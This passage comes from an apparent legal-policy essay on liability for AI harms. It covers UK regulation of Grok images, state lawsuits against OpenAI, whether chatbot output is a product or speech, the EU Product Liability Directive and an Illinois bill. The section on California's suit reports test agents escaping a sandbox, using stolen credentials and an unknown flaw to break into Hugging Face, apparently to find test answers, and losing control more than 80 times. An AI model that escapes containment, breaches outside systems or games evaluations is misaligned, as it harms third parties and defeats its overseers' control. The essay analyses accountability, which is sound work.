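Private lawsuits like Asato's matter more because the regulator, Ofcom, can address only part of the problem. The Online Safety Act covers services where users share content with each other, search services, and services that publish pornography. Ofcom's *Investigation into X, and scope of the Online Safety Act* (2026) explains that a chatbot falls outside the Act if it doesn't let users interact with each other, doesn't search several websites or databases, and can't generate pornography.

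The Act doesn't cover everything that a regulated chatbot produces. If Grok posts a fake bikini picture on X, the Act applies because other users can see it. If someone makes the same picture in the separate Grok app, the Act generally doesn't apply unless the app searched the internet to make the picture or lets users share it with each other. The Act does apply to pornographic pictures made in the app, but it requires age checks to keep children away, which don't protect the person in the picture. In February 2026, Ofcom therefore said that it could investigate X but couldn't investigate the standalone Grok service for creating illegal images.

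Under the Act, a developer that knows its image tool is easy to abuse faces more legal risk when images are posted publicly than when they are generated privately. That may be one reason why X's January restrictions worked better on the public Grok account than in the app. The Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data protection regulator, isn't bound by this distinction. In February it opened an investigation into X and xAI, including whether they had built in safeguards against harmful images made from personal data, so it could address some of Asato's questions before the court does.

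Parliament had already made it a crime to create or request an intimate image of an adult without consent, but the offence wasn't in force when the abuse on X began. Simmons & Simmons' *Grok, generative AI and the UK Online Safety Act* (2026) reports that the government responded by bringing it into force on 6 February. The offence applies mainly to users. Ministers also confirmed plans to criminalise supplying "nudification" tools, which would make the companies that build them responsible, although a ban on tools made for undressing people might not cover a general image model. Later in February, the government said it would legislate to extend the Online Safety Act's duties on illegal content to all chatbots, which would remove the advantage of moving abuse from a public feed to a private app.

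### The American states against OpenAI

Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June 2026. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) accuses them of advertising ChatGPT as safe and reliable while knowing it was dangerous. According to the state, the chatbot has helped mass shooters, encouraged vulnerable people to kill themselves and got children addicted. No court has decided whether any of these allegations are true.

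PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) counts ten claims in the suit, including negligence, strict liability and public nuisance. The claims under Florida's consumer protection law are the most unusual for a dispute about AI safety. To prove deception, the state has to show that a statement or omission was likely to mislead a reasonable consumer, but not that a particular answer caused a particular death, which is often the hardest thing to prove in a negligence case.

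The law allows a penalty of up to $10,000 for each wilful violation, and a violation is wilful if the company "knew or should have known" that its conduct was unfair or deceptive. If a developer kept advertising its safeguards as robust after receiving a report of a severe jailbreak, it would find it hard to deny that the violation was wilful. The total penalty would depend heavily on how a court counted violations. A misleading advertisement seen by 100,000 people might count as one violation, with a penalty of up to $10,000, or as 100,000 violations, with a penalty of up to $1 billion.

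A developer can reduce this risk by fixing the jailbreak or by promising less, and promising less is cheaper. Florida tries to make promising less insufficient by also treating a failure to warn of ChatGPT's dangers as deceptive. If the courts accept this argument, a developer would have to fix a serious flaw or tell the public about it. If they don't, the law might mostly make companies' advertising more accurate.

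More states sued OpenAI in October. At least eight allege that its chatbot has hurt children and has deceived adults by giving dangerous medical advice, encouraging paranoia and coaching suicide or violence, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). OpenAI answered that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving it. Rulings in these cases would show how far states can regulate AI safety with ordinary consumer law. A ruling in Florida's case would also decide whether a chief executive can be personally liable.

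Many of these accusations concern what ChatGPT told people in distress, not people who set out to misuse it. Three private lawsuits over the April 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University are closer to misuse. In one, a widow says ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack. OpenAI asked a federal court to dismiss all three. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that OpenAI argued in one of the cases that it couldn't have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone. OpenAI also argues that a chatbot isn't liable when a criminal uses factual information, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*.

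The defence about factual information is good if the gunman asked only for information he could have found in any library. The defence about the company's knowledge depends on what he typed. If courts accept that a company knows nothing about a conversation until an employee reads it, they will give companies a reason not to monitor conversations. Courts would do better to ask what a reasonable monitoring system would have detected.

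### Is a chatbot's answer a product or speech?

OpenAI also told the Florida court that ChatGPT isn't a product. If a court agrees, the plaintiffs lose their claims for a defective product and have to prove negligence or something similar. Developers can also try to defeat these claims by arguing that a chatbot's answers are speech protected by the First Amendment. The widow in the Florida State University litigation argues that free speech doesn't excuse OpenAI's conduct (Law360, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*).

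The most important ruling so far came in May 2025, in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. A mother alleged that a Character.AI chatbot contributed to the suicide of her 14-year-old son. A judge in Florida refused to dismiss her claim for defective design. The judge treated the app as a product to the extent that the claim concerned its design rather than the ideas in the conversations. She also declined, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech. The parties then settled, so no higher court reviewed her reasoning.

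Lawyers disagree about how broadly to read the ruling. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026) describes it as rejecting the argument that software can never be a product. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* says it left open whether this chatbot was a product. The narrower reading is safer because the judge was deciding only whether the claims could go ahead.

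Her distinction between design and ideas would help many victims of misuse. If a jailbroken model gives a criminal instructions, the missing filter is part of the design even though the instructions are content. A developer that knew about the jailbreak and had a workable filter available would have a weak defense. If courts instead treated the whole claim as an attack on speech, a known flaw would expose the developer to much less liability.

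Columbia Journalism Review's *Does AI have speech rights?* reported in July 2026 that courts still hadn't given definitive guidance on whether AI output is protected speech. Technology companies compare chatbots to video games and to the way social networks select posts, both of which courts have protected. Critics reply that a model has no intention to communicate anything, but this seems to overlook the people who train it, who do choose some of what it will say. Still, they didn't choose to have it explain how to attack somebody's network, and usually they tried to prevent that, so it is hard to see why output that gets past a safeguard should count as the company's message.

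The free-speech defence could also hurt companies in other cases. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) reports that Google failed in July to end a lawsuit over false statements made by its AI. A company that says a model's answers are the company's own speech will find it harder to deny responsibility for false ones, or to call the model a neutral tool, as xAI did when it sued one of its users.

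A San Francisco court may issue the next important ruling. The Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026) addresses a request to coordinate lawsuits against OpenAI, including the one by Adam Raine's parents. The court brought together twelve cases in February, according to National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026), so a single decision on whether ChatGPT is a product could affect all of them. According to Mondaq, the court hadn't yet decided whether OpenAI owed Raine a duty, or whether ChatGPT was defective or caused his death.

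A separate federal case concerns a man who killed his mother and then himself, allegedly after ChatGPT played a role. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports that Judge Richard Seeborg refused in April to dismiss or pause the case. He ruled only on how far it overlapped with the state cases, so the ruling isn't evidence that he thinks a chatbot is a product.

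### California and the Hugging Face break-in

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over a July break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's own agents, which the company was testing at the time. No customer or outside attacker misused the agents, so OpenAI can't blame a user, and the question in the case is whether it should have foreseen that its safeguards would fail.

OpenAI accepts the basic facts. It announced on 21 July that an agent had escaped from a supposedly isolated testing environment, then used stolen credentials and a previously unknown flaw to get into Hugging Face's servers. KQED reports that OpenAI had told the models to hack as part of the test, but not to leave the test or attack another company. According to OpenAI, the models had inferred that Hugging Face might be storing the test answers.

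The dispute is over what OpenAI knew and what it told the public. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". Rob Bonta, the attorney general, alleges that OpenAI removed safeguards from models it knew were dangerous and tested them in an environment it knew was flawed. He says the company ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped, and learned of the attack days later from Hugging Face. He also says OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing.

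Bonta accuses OpenAI of unfair competition, which in California includes deceptive and unlawful business practices, and of creating a public nuisance, a danger to the community that a court can order someone to remove. In *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, Smalley (2026) reports that Bonta wants penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each by both defendants, the total would be $400,000 (80 × 2 × $2,500), a very small sum for OpenAI. Bonta also wants the company ordered to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones, which could cost it far more.

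OpenAI replied that the lawsuit appeared to single it out for a problem "that's been identified by every major AI lab". It pointed to the technical and independent reports it had published, the organisations it had notified and its stronger safeguards. OpenAI deserves some credit for the reports. But a danger is easier to foresee when every laboratory has identified it, and a company isn't excused because its competitors are equally careless, as in the tugboat case.

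OpenAI has a better defence for testing models without their usual safeguards. Developers need to know the most dangerous things a model can do, and they can't learn that from a model that refuses every request. If OpenAI was at fault, it was for weak containment and slow monitoring, not for running the test. An order banning such tests outright would make the public less safe.

A ruling for California would make it expensive to continue testing after the first signs of escape. It could also make companies reluctant to count their failures, since Bonta is now using OpenAI's own count of 80 against it. A judge could reduce that risk by penalising OpenAI for what it hid or failed to fix, rather than for keeping count. Bonta says OpenAI hid a good deal and answered his subpoenas mainly with public information and redacted documents.

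Other states are still investigating. The Iowa Attorney General (2026) published a multistate letter to OpenAI, dated 4 August, about the break-in. Later that month, Alabama subpoenaed the company in an investigation of its oversight and safeguards (Alabama Attorney General, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026).

### The EU's new product liability rules

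Article 4 of the European Union's revised Product Liability Directive (Directive 2024/2853) lists software as a product, settling a question that American courts are still debating. Under the preamble, this includes AI systems and software supplied over the internet. An injured person must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not that the maker was careless. Software is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires.

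The directive lets only individuals claim compensation, and only for death, injury, damaged property or lost data. It excludes some property and data used for work. The table assumes that an AI system is defective and caused the loss.

| Loss | Does the directive cover it? |
|---|---|
| A hijacked agent destroys a family's digital photographs | Yes, as loss of personal data |
| A criminal uses a jailbroken model to spoil $2 million of food in a company's warehouse | No, because the owner is a business |
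| A pensioner loses $5,000 to an AI-written scam | No, because the loss is purely financial |
| A woman's colleagues see a fake nude picture of her | Only if she suffers a medically recognised psychological injury |

For harms it covers, the directive is strict on developers that delay repairs. A maker can normally avoid liability by showing that the defect probably didn't exist when the product went on sale. Under Article 11, it can't use this defence if the defect is due to software within its control, which includes software it can update, or to the lack of an update needed to keep the product safe. Suppose a company launches a hosted agent in January 2027, somebody publishes a way to hijack it in March, and an attacker uses the method in June. The company can't avoid liability by proving that nobody knew the method in January.

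The directive doesn't itself require anyone to issue updates, but it makes the company pay if the lack of an update causes harm. According to the preamble, the company isn't responsible if it supplied the update and the owner failed to install it. This gives the publisher of a commercial open-weight model another reason to release a fixed version.

Under Article 13, if a defect and a third party's act together cause damage, the maker still owes the victim the full amount, though it may try to recover some of it from the third party. The preamble gives the example of someone exploiting a security flaw. Article 15 stops a maker from excluding its liability to the victim by contract, so terms of use like xAI's wouldn't remove it.

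These rules fit prompt injection well, because the user has done nothing wrong and the software fails under attack. They fit deliberate misuse less well. A court must consider a product's reasonably foreseeable use, which according to the preamble includes misuse that isn't unreasonable, such as a machine operator losing concentration. That is very different from a criminal spending a week jailbreaking a model. The preamble also says that information isn't a product, and the EU's highest court ruled in 2021 that printing a harmful health tip didn't make a newspaper defective. A developer could argue that dangerous instructions from a jailbroken chatbot are information too. So the directive may expose developers to substantial liability for hijacked agents but very little for dangerous answers.

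Proof should be easier than in an ordinary negligence case. Once a victim has shown a plausible claim, a court can order the company to disclose evidence. If the company doesn't, the court must presume that the product was defective, unless the company proves otherwise. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the victim shows that the defect or link is likely. A company therefore gains less by keeping no test results than it would under negligence. Unless national law removes the defence, a company can still argue that scientific knowledge was not advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect, but it can't plausibly argue this about a jailbreak that somebody has already reported.

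Free and open-source software is exempt if its maker develops or supplies it outside a commercial activity. The exemption protects a volunteer who publishes a small model, but probably wouldn't protect a company that gives away weights to attract paying customers. If a travel agency builds the volunteer's model into a booking assistant, the agency can be liable for a defect in the model, while the volunteer is not. The agency should therefore check who will repair a free model before choosing it.

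A model on sale before the cut-off date stays under the old rules unless its maker changes it substantially. This gives developers another small reason to keep older models on the market.

### Illinois and the biggest disasters

In 2026, Illinois legislators considered a bill that would have made it easier for companies to avoid paying for harm, while the EU was making it harder. Senate Bill 3444 covered "critical harms" from the most advanced models, such as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people or at least $1 billion of property damage. A developer wouldn't have been liable for such a harm if it hadn't acted intentionally or recklessly in causing the harm and had published reports on its safety, security and transparency.

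OpenAI supported the bill as a way to reduce the most serious risks while still letting people use the technology, and said it would help avoid conflicting state rules. Anthropic opposed the bill because it thought companies should remain accountable as well as be open about their safety work. The bill didn't become law, and Illinois passed its incident-reporting law instead.

The bill would have protected companies against the wrong harms. A developer could have been liable if its carelessness contributed to injuring 99 people, but could have escaped liability if it contributed to injuring 100. Even Ball, who wants to protect certified developers from lawsuits, accepts that the protection might stop above some threshold.

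Under the bill, a developer that knew of a severe flaw and ignored it might still have been reckless, and so lost the protection, while one that carelessly failed to look for flaws would have been much safer. The safest course for a company would therefore have been to publish the required reports and avoid learning anything a court might later call a warning.
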